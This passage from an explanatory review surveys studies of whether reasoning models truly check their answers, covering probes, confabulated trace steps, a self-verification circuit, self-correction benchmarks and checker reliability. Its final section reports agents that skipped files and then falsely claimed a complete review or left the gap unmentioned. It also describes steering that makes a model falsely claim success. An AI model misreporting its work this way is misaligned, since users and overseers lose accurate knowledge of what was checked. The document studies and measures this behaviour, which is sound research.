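| 0.3 or less | No | Agreement |

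On average, the two agreed on 61.9% of steps, but agreement ranged from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning benchmark to 91.6% for a distilled 7-billion-weight model on knowledge questions.

The study then sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping types and classed 58.0% of them as "confabulated steps", which it describes as text that a model writes after it has settled on an answer. These steps made up 57.6% of mismatches in the Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights and 37.4% in the version distilled from R1. The distilled model had many more mismatches of another type, in which the internal signal and the text strongly disagreed.

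The method tracks only the correct answer, so it provides limited evidence about when a model commits to an answer. If a model settles on 23 adults at the start and never mentions the correct answer, 25, every step counts as agreement, even though the model may have decided before the trace shows it. If the model changes its mind from 23 to 24, the probability of 25 can stay near zero throughout, so the method misses the change.

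The definition of a confabulated step is also broader than the description suggests. Any mismatch counts if the probability of the correct answer changes by less than 0.02. This includes steps where the text is ahead of the model, so a step can count even if the model hasn't committed to an answer. For example, all 5,880 of Gemma 3 27B's mismatches counted as confabulated because the model's design compresses its output probabilities.

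About 85% of confabulated steps were in responses that failed the study's separate test for early commitment, which requires the model to settle on the answer at least two steps before stating it. The 58.0% is therefore better read as the share of mismatches where the probability of the correct answer barely changed than as the share that came after the model had settled on an answer.

### Do answers ever change during "confabulated" steps?

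The study's main evidence that these steps are empty is that the model's answer never changed during them. This result follows almost entirely from how the researchers selected the steps. Suppose a check in the ticket problem finds a total of 395 and the probability of the current answer falls from 0.85 to 0.40. That change is far larger than 0.02, so the step can't count as confabulated. The same rule would exclude any check that suddenly raised serious doubt about a correct answer. Within the sample, only a long series of tiny changes could have produced a new answer.

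The researchers also cut traces at confabulated steps and made the models answer. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher than when they cut the same traces one or two steps away, which they take as evidence that the remaining text was unnecessary. But for each trace they had chosen the confabulated step where the correct answer had the highest probability, so cutting there should favour correct answers whatever the text contains. Even so, the difference disappeared on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 (−0.3 points) and on GPQA-Diamond (−0.6).

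A better test kept the trace at full length and replaced one confabulated step with text from another problem. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when the researchers replaced a different step. This supports the view that many confabulated steps contribute little, although the difference is small because replacing any one of the other steps also had little effect. On PrOntoQA, a benchmark of logical deductions, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so at least some of the steps there mattered.

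### An early answer can still be tested

A model that has an answer early can still check it. For example, it may favour 25 adults from the first line, then later work out 12 × 25 + 7 × 15 and compare the total with 405. A probe would detect "25" with high confidence before, during and after this check, but it would do the same if the model had copied 405 without doing the sum.

In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. R1 considered each option, and the probe's confidence reached 90% for the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 began discussing the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90% from the start. R1 wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three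 times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

The timing study also found that many answers could still change at the end of the trace. Adding "Wait, let me verify each step" to finished reasoning raised average accuracy by 20.0 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 9.6 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but by only 0.7 points for Gemma 3 27B. The prompt sometimes lowered accuracy, as when Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87.5% to 65.0% on PrOntoQA. The tests used 40 problems per benchmark, and on GPQA-Diamond two models started at 0% and 10%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the gain on that benchmark probably came from getting the model to give a usable answer at all.

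### Can researchers read whether an answer is right?

To check its work, a model needs some way of telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a sign of this ability in five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and in Alibaba's QwQ-32B. They divided each reasoning trace at words such as "wait" and "double-check", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the candidate answer in each part and judge whether it was right. They then trained a probe to predict that judgement from the model's hidden state at the end of each part.

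For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on competition mathematics had an AUROC of 0.84 on problems of that kind, where 0.5 is chance. The same probe scored 0.83 on grade-school mathematics but only 0.63 on logic questions. A probe trained on the logic questions reached just 0.67. If the model has a general internal signal that an answer is correct, these probes did not capture it well.

The probes were also fairly well calibrated on familiar problems. Calibration error measures the average gap between a probe's confidence and the share of answers that are right. If 70% of the answers scored 0.8 are right, the gap for that group is 0.1. The paper describes the errors as below 0.1, but its table contains values up to 0.14. The error rose to between 0.25 and 0.28 when a probe trained on easier mathematics was used on answers to AIME problems.

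Zhang and colleagues used a probe to predict, to some extent, whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. A tenth of the way through a part of the trace, the probe's accuracy was 14 points below its peak of 79%. But accuracy can be misleading here because about 77% of the candidate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have been almost as accurate as the probe at its peak.

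The researchers used the probe to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B once the probe scored an answer above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, this saved about 24% of tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. With 0.9, it saved 19% and accuracy didn't change. Stopping after a fixed number of candidate answers was less accurate, at about 82.5% compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same token count. The researchers conclude that models encode whether their answers are correct but don't use this information efficiently.

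Part of the result has a simpler explanation. Models get most easy problems right, so a probe could predict which answers are right by detecting easy problems, even if the model had not evaluated its answers. Such a probe would also save tokens, because it would stop the model early on easy problems and late on hard ones. A stronger test would compare right and wrong answers to the same problem.

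The researchers also found a much weaker signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no reasoning training. They suggest that training on long traces may strengthen the ability to verify. But this model gave only one answer per problem, so its probe was trained on at most 1,000 examples, compared with 6,259 for the reasoning model. The smaller training set could account for some of the difference.

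### A comparison circuit in a Countdown model

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that check its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues also used, with a version of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method. After training, the model always worked the same way. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, it wrote one attempt after another, marking each failure with "(not 28)" and the successful attempt, 40 × 14 / 20, with "(this works)".

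This regular format let the researchers examine the model as it checked, just before it wrote "not" or "this". The logit lens showed words such as "success" and "yes" in the last few layers after a correct attempt. After a wrong attempt, it showed "not" and Chinese words for "does not conform". A probe could distinguish correct from wrong attempts with more than 90% accuracy in most layers.

The researchers then looked for weights that produce this signal. Each layer has a block of neurons as well as attention, and an active neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers to the hidden state. Some neurons push the model towards words like "success" and "correct", others towards "failed" and "incorrect". Disabling the success neurons made the model less certain but usually didn't reverse its verdict, because "this" remained the most probable next word.

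The comparison depended on attention. When the model reached a correct result, 33 of its 576 attention heads put at least 10% of their attention on the target number in the question. Most of these heads were in the first half of the layers, before most of the success neurons. The researchers ranked the heads by how strongly their weights would activate those neurons, and found that disabling three of them, all in layer 17, was enough to stop the check.

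The test used 300 problems that the model had originally solved and marked as solved. With the three heads disabled, the model almost always rejected its correct solutions and kept searching. The success neurons' activity fell sharply, often to zero or below. This is some of the most direct evidence that a written check can correspond to a real comparison, and that the comparison determines what the model does next.

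However, the check covers only part of what a person would verify. Given the numbers 3, 87 and 38 and a target of 46, the model tried 87 − 38 − 3, which equals 46. But it miscalculated the result as 113 and marked the attempt "(not 46)". The comparison was correct, but it relied on the faulty arithmetic, so the model rejected a correct solution.

The researchers could also make the model falsely claim success by adding the probe's "solved" direction to its hidden states. On the same problem, the model then reached 52 and wrote "Yes, we got it!" They give only a few examples, but these suggest that a strong enough internal signal can override a visible mismatch between two numbers.

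### Does a general reasoning model check in the same way?

Lee and colleagues repeated the tests on two other models, including Qwen2.5-3B before reinforcement learning, showing each five solved Countdown examples in the same format. In Qwen2.5-3B, disabling the heads that attend to the target disrupted checks almost every time, but disabling only the three most important heads had a weaker effect. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

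The other was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. It had similar success and failure neurons, but it spread the comparison across many more attention heads. The researchers had to disable 351 of its 1,920 heads to disrupt the check almost every time, and even then the model usually recovered. It would first mark a correct solution as wrong, then write something like "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works."

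In these cases, the second check corrected a real mistake that the researchers caused. The model evidently had another way to compare the numbers, or enough of the original mechanism left to succeed on a second attempt. When the researchers disabled only the heads that directed at least 10% of their attention to the target, the check failed completely in 0.4% of cases and temporarily in 25%.

Even in the small model, the three heads aren't the complete circuit. Ranking the heads in other ways led to different groups, often of 8 to 17 heads, and disabling those groups also stopped the check. Lee and colleagues therefore describe their finding as a critical component of what may be a larger mechanism.

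The task also suits this kind of check unusually well, because the question contains the number that the result has to match. A model could compare a total with the 405 in the ticket problem in a similar way, but it couldn't detect a booking fee missing from an equation like this, because no single number in the question would reveal the error. The researchers expect checks based on general knowledge to use similar internal signals, but they didn't test this.

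### Recovering from planted arithmetic errors

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, studied cases where a model gives the right answer even though its trace ends in a wrong one. They had GPT-5 write the opening of a solution with an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and placed this opening at the start of the model's trace. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B continued from the error and ended its trace with $20, but then gave the correct answer, $18.

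In the three models distilled from R1, 55 to 78% of responses to grade-school problems had a wrong result in the trace but a correct final answer. These models reached the right result within the trace in less than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected itself within the trace in 42.7% of cases on grade-school problems and 81.9% on competition problems. It did so only after the trace in 20.1% and 10.8% of cases, respectively. Someone reading only the traces would therefore see many more corrections in Qwen3-4B than in the distilled models.

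Phan and colleagues interpret the silent corrections as a hidden ability to detect errors, but the models may simply be redoing the calculation. After the trace, they usually write out a short solution, where they can do the sum again. If the trace contains 3 + 4 = 6, a model that calculates 3 + 4 again can get 7 without detecting the error. The researchers tried to rule this out by hiding the question from the model, and separately by making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The silent corrections persisted in both tests, but neither test prevents the model from repeating a calculation, since the numbers it needs may also be in the trace.

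To find an internal signal, they averaged the hidden states during final answers that followed a wrong trace and subtracted the average for answers that followed a correct one. Like the True-Thinking direction, this "critique vector" is a difference between two averages. The logit lens maps it to words such as "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B, and "Wait" and "however" in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

Adding the vector to a model's hidden states made the model better at finding errors, and subtracting it made the model worse. On the grade-school problems with planted errors, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. On ProcessBench, which asks models to find the faulty step in a solution, adding the vector improved error detection by about 5%. In some cases it also made models reject more correct solutions, so part of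 the effect may be a greater tendency to judge solutions wrong.

In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had to find the error in a solution that gave 7 + 2 + 20 as 30. It double-checked the sum, wrote "9 + 20 = 30" and approved the result. This looked like a recalculation, but the model may have copied the 30 already in the text. With the critique vector added, it got 29 and identified the error.

The gains were much smaller on problems without planted errors. On MATH-500, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.4 across the four models. Qwen3-4B gained 5.2 points on the grade-school benchmark GSM8K, but this gain is hard to interpret because the model's starting accuracy was only 57.7%, compared with 96% on GSM8K problems in another of the study's tests.

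Silent correction was also much rarer when the models made their own mistakes. In the study, the recovery rate was 1.9% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K and below 1% in all other cases. These are shares of all problems, including those with nothing to correct. As a share of the traces that ended in a wrong result, the 1.9% rises to about 11%, and the other rates range from zero to about 9%, still far below the rates for planted errors. But most of the planted errors were in problems the models could normally solve, while their own wrong traces came from problems they had just failed.

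## Can a model catch its own errors?

The simplest way to test a model's checking is to have it review its answer without outside help. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) describes this setting, called intrinsic self-correction, in which one model answers, criticises and revises without tools, an answer key or human feedback. Improvement that depends on outside help doesn't show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

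### Early models often got worse after a review

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again based on the review. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
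|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

When asked to review its answers, GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of them on GSM8K. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often seem somewhat relevant, so a request to look for problems may push the model towards another option. The wording of the request also affected accuracy. Llama-2 scored 58.0% on GSM8K after one review with a different prompt, but none of the three prompts the researchers compared improved on the first answers.

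Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues point out that some of these studies used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model got another try only if it was wrong. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, fixing 57% of its wrong answers. But each question has five options, and guessing at random among the untried ones would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds.

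These results are out of date because none of the models had modern reasoning training. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports how often newer models find the first mistake in a worked solution. On multistep arithmetic, GPT-4 found it in 44.0% of cases, the open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B in 90.3% and OpenAI's o3 in 91.0%.

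Reasoning training may explain only part of this, since newer models are better in many ways. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B allow a closer comparison. The reasoning version scored about the same as the ordinary one on arithmetic (76.4% against 76.0%), but much higher on finding mistakes in sorted word lists (50.8% against 2.8%).

Evidence on whether newer models benefit from an extra review is mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports sizeable gains, especially on complex tasks, and steadier results when models could consult outside sources. Reasoning models already check their own work, so adding a separate review tests only whether it can fix what that checking missed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) therefore cautions that its tests of such models don't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

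### Recovering from planted errors

Von Recum and colleagues also tested whether models can correct course within a trace. They took traces from nine open-weight reasoning models, cut them off at five different points and inserted text such as a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued from the inserted text eight separate times, and it counted as having recovered if at least five of the continuations reached the right answer.

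On 600 competition problems, the models nearly always recovered from wrong steps, although the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, did so less often. The two strongest models recovered more than 99% of the time, even after five wrong steps with reasoning between them.

Recovery made the traces longer. Across the nine models, the median increase was 16% after a wrong step, 20% after an invented fact and 158% after the Wikipedia text. Even a correct step written by another model added 6%. The mean increases are much higher because of one model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, whose traces grew about fivefold even when the inserted step was correct.

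Models often responded to an insertion with doubt. After the researchers inserted an invented rule about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem statement. Sentences expressing doubt normally made up about 15% of the text. Their share rose after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers instead paraphrased the trace so far, which made it sound more certain, the share fell to about 8% and accuracy fell more consistently than after any planted error. The paraphrase also changed other features of the style, so the loss of doubt may not fully explain the drop in accuracy.

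The high recovery rates come with two reservations. All nine models had already solved every problem in the test, so a model could recover by starting again from the question. Some of the "wrong" steps may have been right. In the paper's printed example, the "wrong" step correctly restates the problem: putting a 5 before a two-digit number gives 500 plus the number, and this sum is 12 less than nine times the number.

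A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model detected the error either, since Phan and colleagues often found correct answers after traces in which the model hadn't corrected a planted error.

The kind of error also matters. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first steps of a GSM8K solution, either correct or altered, and asked them to finish it. They used 100 problems for each type of alteration. The table shows the change in accuracy from correct to altered openings in percentage points, on average and for a small and a large model.

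| Change to the opening | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in a calculation | −18.0 | −58 | −7 |
| Different units | −8.6 | −33 | −8 |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | −2.8 | −7 | 0 |
| Missing steps | −2.2 | −15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant extra text | −0.4 | −6 | 0 |

One altered opening contained the equation 40 − 7 = 89. Google's Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, used 33 and solved the problem. GPT-4o mini received an opening with 42 + 14 = 54 and halved the 54 to get a wrong answer of 27. The false equations attributed to the author probably did less harm because the correct equation still appeared beside them.

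The result for units is harder to interpret. In one example, the opening correctly converted 160 minutes into 9,600 seconds, and GPT-4o mini answered 9,600 although the question asked for minutes. But Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that many of the questions don't name a unit, so some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable.

The planted calculation errors were also easy to spot. The researchers replaced results at random, so 9 × 4 could become 15, while a model's own errors tend to be more plausible. And the models seem to have treated the opening as someone else's work, since Gemini called it "the partial solution".

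### The same error in a user's text and in the model's own

Models can be much more likely to correct an error in a user's message than the same error in their own response. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's response. For example, a model would explain that the answer is 2 if a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but it could stop without correcting the error if its own response already began "The answer is 3".

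Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A blind spot of 0% means the error's position makes no difference, and 100% means the model never recovers from the error in its own text. The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of errors in its own text, but from 79.3% when Tsui added "Wait".

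So these models could often correct the error but didn't start correcting it. One reason may be that a response usually ends after a complete answer, while a user's message calls for a reply. Tsui's design can't separate the effect of who the text is attributed to from the effect of starting a new response.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary fine-tuning examples, which rarely contain words such as "Wait" or "However". Among traces from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 of these words in one set and 170 in another. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) argues that better training methods don't explain why writing a token should make an error in it harder to detect.

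Reasoning models generally have little or no blind spot. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, R1-Distill-Llama-70B answered correctly 91.6% of the time when the error was in its own text and 88.9% when it was in the user's. But the smaller R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a blind spot of 49% on trivial questions.

Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. For the rest, the models apparently made the same mistake again or lacked the knowledge to see it.

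*RiddleBench* (2025) found a similar weakness in a reasoning model. QwQ-32B recognised flawed reasoning in 44.1% of cases when another model had written it, and in 17.3% when the reasoning was its own. The paper calls this self-confirmation bias, but a model that repeated its first misreading of a riddle would show the same gap.

### Changing only the checker

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of checker matters by varying only the checker in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*. Three small models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, each wrote four solutions to every GSM8K problem, and two of them did the same for harder problem sets. When the four answers disagreed, the checker judged whether one solution for each distinct answer was sound. A fixed rule then chose an accepted answer, or the most common answer if the checker had accepted none.

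The checker was either the model that had written the solutions or OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b. Both received the same solutions and instructions.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: most common answer | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Accuracy: solver checks itself | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Accuracy: gpt-oss-120b checks | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| Right solutions accepted: solver | 57.0% | 56.3% | 44.6% |
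| Right solutions accepted: gpt-oss-120b | 86.7% | 60.8% | 25.0% |
| Wrong solutions accepted: solver | 36.5% | 43.3% | 42.5% |
| Wrong solutions accepted: gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

The solvers accepted their own wrong derivations 8 to 85 times as often as the independent checker, gpt-oss-120b, did. The paper reports an order-of-magnitude gap for derivations in general, but that is not true when right and wrong ones are counted together. On GSM8K, the solvers accepted about 43% of everything they checked, and gpt-oss-120b accepted about 31%. The solvers' main weakness was that they could barely tell right derivations from wrong ones. On JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions, they accepted both at nearly the same rate.

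In one GSM8K problem, Sara earns $4 for each mowing after the first four. The solver quoted that condition word for word during its check, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing. The researchers looked at 41 self-checks of problems with an altered condition like this one. In 83% of them, the solver discussed the condition but still approved the solution that misused it. Someone rereading the ticket problem could likewise mention the booking fee and still approve 12a + 7c = 405.

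On GSM8K, the choice of checker mattered more than the format of the check. Agrawal and colleagues had required the checker to quote the relevant facts and test each condition, but gpt-oss-120b did better when it could reason freely, reaching 94.1%, 66.0% and 36.7% on the three sets.

It is hard to say whether the larger model succeeded because it was independent or because it was better at mathematics. It also came from a different model family than the solvers and had different reasoning training, and it may have solved many of the problems itself while checking them. It had also helped select half of the problems, but it still improved accuracy by 2.8 to 6.7 points on the other half.

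### What is a pass worth?

The value of a passed check depends on how often the checker passes wrong answers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an answer is right after a pass:

P(right | pass) = P(right) · P(pass | right) / [P(right) · P(pass | right) + P(wrong) · P(pass | wrong)]

In a hypothetical example, a solver gets 800 of 1,000 answers right and 200 wrong. Two checkers both accept 98% of the right answers, but one accepts 90% of the wrong answers and the other accepts 20%.

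| | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 784 | 784 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 180 | 40 |
| Chance that a passed answer is right | 784 / 964 = 81% | 784 / 824 = 95% |
| Chance that a failed answer is right | 16 / 36 = 44% | 16 / 176 = 9% |

The lenient checker's approval raises confidence in an answer only from 80% to 81%, although this checker approves nearly every right answer. Its rejection is more informative, but 44% of the answers it rejects are right.

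The same calculation is easier with odds. The odds that an answer is right start at 4 to 1, and a pass multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong). This ratio is about 1.09 for the lenient checker and 4.9 for the strict one. On GSM8K, Agrawal and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.6 for solvers checking their own solutions and 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b. About 34% of the solutions were right. Among those that passed, 45% were right when the solver checked its own work and 96% when gpt-oss-120b checked it.

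The ratio can also be used to decide when a check should overrule a vote. On part of GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time. A pass for the single-vote answer therefore outweighs the majority only if the ratio is more than about 32. The ratio for the solver's own approval is far lower, so letting that approval overturn such a majority will usually do harm.

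Repeating a check helps only if the second check can catch errors that the first missed. If the strict checker made its mistakes independently each time, passing it twice would raise confidence in an answer to 99%. But suppose the 40 wrong answers that pass all leave out a booking fee, and the second check misses the omission too. Those 40 pass again, and confidence stays at about 95%.

### When is checking easier than solving?

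A model can check its own work well when checking takes less skill than solving. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, list tests that take little work for different kinds of problem. Each test looks for a property that every right answer has, so an answer that fails is wrong, though one that passes may still be wrong.

The main example is 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. The answer must end in 7, because 4 × 8 ends in 2 and 2 + 5 = 7. Checking the last digit therefore catches a wrong answer of 138 but misses a wrong answer of 137.

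| Problem | Cheap test | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sums and products | Last digit | Those that are off by a multiple of 10 |
| Word problems | Plausible size | Any wrong number of plausible size |
| Linear equations | Substitution | None, if there is only one solution |
| Logical conditions | Test every condition | None |
| The opposite strand of a DNA sequence | Length and number of each base | The right bases in the wrong order |

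Checking an answer can take far less work than finding one. If a logic problem has 20 unknowns that are each true or false, there are more than a million combinations to search, but testing a proposed one takes a single pass through the conditions. Exact division has no such shortcut for checking the last digit of the answer, because the last digits of the two numbers don't determine it. For example, 24 ÷ 4 is 6 and 44 ÷ 4 is 11, although both divide a number ending in 4 by 4.

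How useful a quick test is depends on the errors a solver makes. If the last digits of wrong answers were random, only a tenth of them would pass the last-digit test, and a pass would raise confidence from 80% to about 98%. But carrying errors often leave the last digit unchanged. The error in the ticket problem, 405 − 280 = 115, passes the test because 115 and the correct answer, 125, both end in 5. No comparably quick test would catch a missing booking fee, since finding it requires interpreting the question again.

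Kawada and Kellis tested twelve models on three separate tasks: solving a problem, judging a proposed answer, and solving the problem after a user or tool had suggested that answer. Models could sometimes verify answers they could not produce. But they also used suggested answers that they had rejected in the judging task. On problems with logical conditions, they adopted 93 to 100% of the wrong suggestions they had judged invalid.

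The model was most likely to accept a wrong suggestion when it already assigned that answer a high probability, as with its own most common wrong answer. A second copy of a model is therefore a risky source of advice, because it tends to suggest the errors that the first copy is most likely to accept.

### A review can't supply a missing fact

Checking by reasoning fails when the answer depends on a fact the model doesn't know. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, asked four models for properties of chemical compounds and crystals, such as molecular formulas and formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). When the models stated a formula, it was wrong 22% of the time. The error rate was zero for well-known compounds but 58% for the most recent ones.

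Asking the models to criticise and revise their answers changed the error rates for formulas and crystal structures by at most one percentage point. For formation energies, the error rate rose from 31% to 38%, because the models corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 right ones wrong. A model that remembers a wrong formula has no correct one to compare it with when it rereads its answer.

The researchers then had a program look up the models' claims in chemical databases and give a model the correct value when it found a mismatch. Errors in formulas fell from 22% to 4%. Almost all of the improvement came from two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro (from 20% to 2%) and Qwen3-235B (from 46% to 1%). GPT-5.5 started with an error rate of only 1%.

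For formation energies, Polat and colleagues also flagged answers when repeated attempts gave different values. This raised the share of errors caught from 19% to about 95% where the program could extract a value, but it didn't lower the error rate. Many of the flagged answers were right, and because the flag didn't include the correct value, models often replaced one wrong number with another.

An outside reference can also mislead a checker. The program flagged 116 answers about band gaps, which determine how well a material conducts electricity, but 107 of them matched experimental measurements. The database contained theoretical values, which tend to be too low.

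### When checking overturns right answers

A model that reviews its answers risks changing ones that were already right. *Think Again or Think Longer?* had Qwen3-4B solve problems and then test each answer in at least two ways, changing it only if a test failed. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.3%. The model made about 8% of its right answers wrong and corrected about 8% of its wrong ones. Accuracy fell because the model had started with more than three times as many right answers as wrong ones.

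Equal rates can produce the opposite result for a weaker solver, as they did when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted a small model to reconsider. In general, a review raises accuracy only if

(share of wrong answers fixed) / (share of right answers spoiled) > (number of right answers) / (number of wrong answers)

If a model is right 80% of the time, reviewing its answers raises accuracy only if the review fixes wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, the fix rate has to be more than 19 times the spoil rate.

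Some apparent corrections only finish an interrupted solution. Qwen3-4B reached its token limit on 38 of 1,319 GSM8K problems, and checking raised accuracy on these from 15.8% to 52.6%. On the solutions it had completed, checking lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%, so overall accuracy stayed at 93.4% while the number of tokens more than doubled.

Checking raised accuracy much more on MATH500, from 59.0% to 75.5%, but many of the first attempts had again been cut off. Doubling the token limit for the first attempt, without a separate check, raised accuracy to 76.0% and used about 5,100 tokens per problem instead of 8,100.

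Checking only the attempts that seemed likely to benefit reduced the harm. A small classifier chose about 48% of the MATH500 attempts for checking, based on the text and signs such as whether the model had reached its limit. Accuracy was 76.3%, and the share of problems where a right answer became wrong fell from 2.2% to 1.0%. Selective checking still used about 7,100 tokens per problem, more than the longer first attempt.

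Checking can use more tokens than solving. In Agrawal and colleagues' GSM8K tests, the four solutions to a problem took about 2,400 tokens on average, while a structured check by gpt-oss-120b took about 4,000. The researchers reduced token use by checking only when the solutions disagreed, which happened on 26% of GSM8K problems. But on JEEBench, 46% of the answers on which all four solutions agreed were wrong, and this method never checked them.

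## When an agent says it tested its work, did it?

An agent can run programs, open files and search folders, and the software around it records each action and its result. This makes some claims about checking much easier to settle. Researchers can read the log to find out whether an agent ran its tests, whereas they have to alter the trace or examine hidden states to find out whether a model did the sum behind "12 × 25 + 7 × 15 = 405". A log can show that a file's contents reached the model, but not whether the model paid attention to them. It can also show that a test passed, though that doesn't guarantee the test was a good one.

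### Files that agents never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' reports with their logs. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks. Agents audit the security of a billing service, review the settings of a cloud system, decide whether payments software is ready for release, plan a software team's work from its backlog, and vet a collection of mathematical proofs. Each task involves 100 to 519 files and contains one to four planted defects. The prompt asks the agent to report the scope of its review.

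Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. The researchers used a lenient standard, counting a file as opened if even one line found only in that file appeared in the output of the agent's tools.

Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). Claude Opus 4.8 then read the final reports from these runs and sorted them into three groups. The table shows the results for six of the models.

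| Model | Runs with unopened files | Of these: claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
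| All twelve models | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it claims a full review or doesn't mention the gap. Of the incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok-4.6 and Claude Fable 5 had almost the same rate, but Fable usually made a false statement while Grok usually left out the gap.

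In the most extreme published example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments software, but compiling a file doesn't display its contents, and the agent never opened 85 of the modules.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, because the comparison combines all five, and they varied in both the difficulty of the defects and the rate of false claims. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), but they at least warned the user that the review was incomplete.

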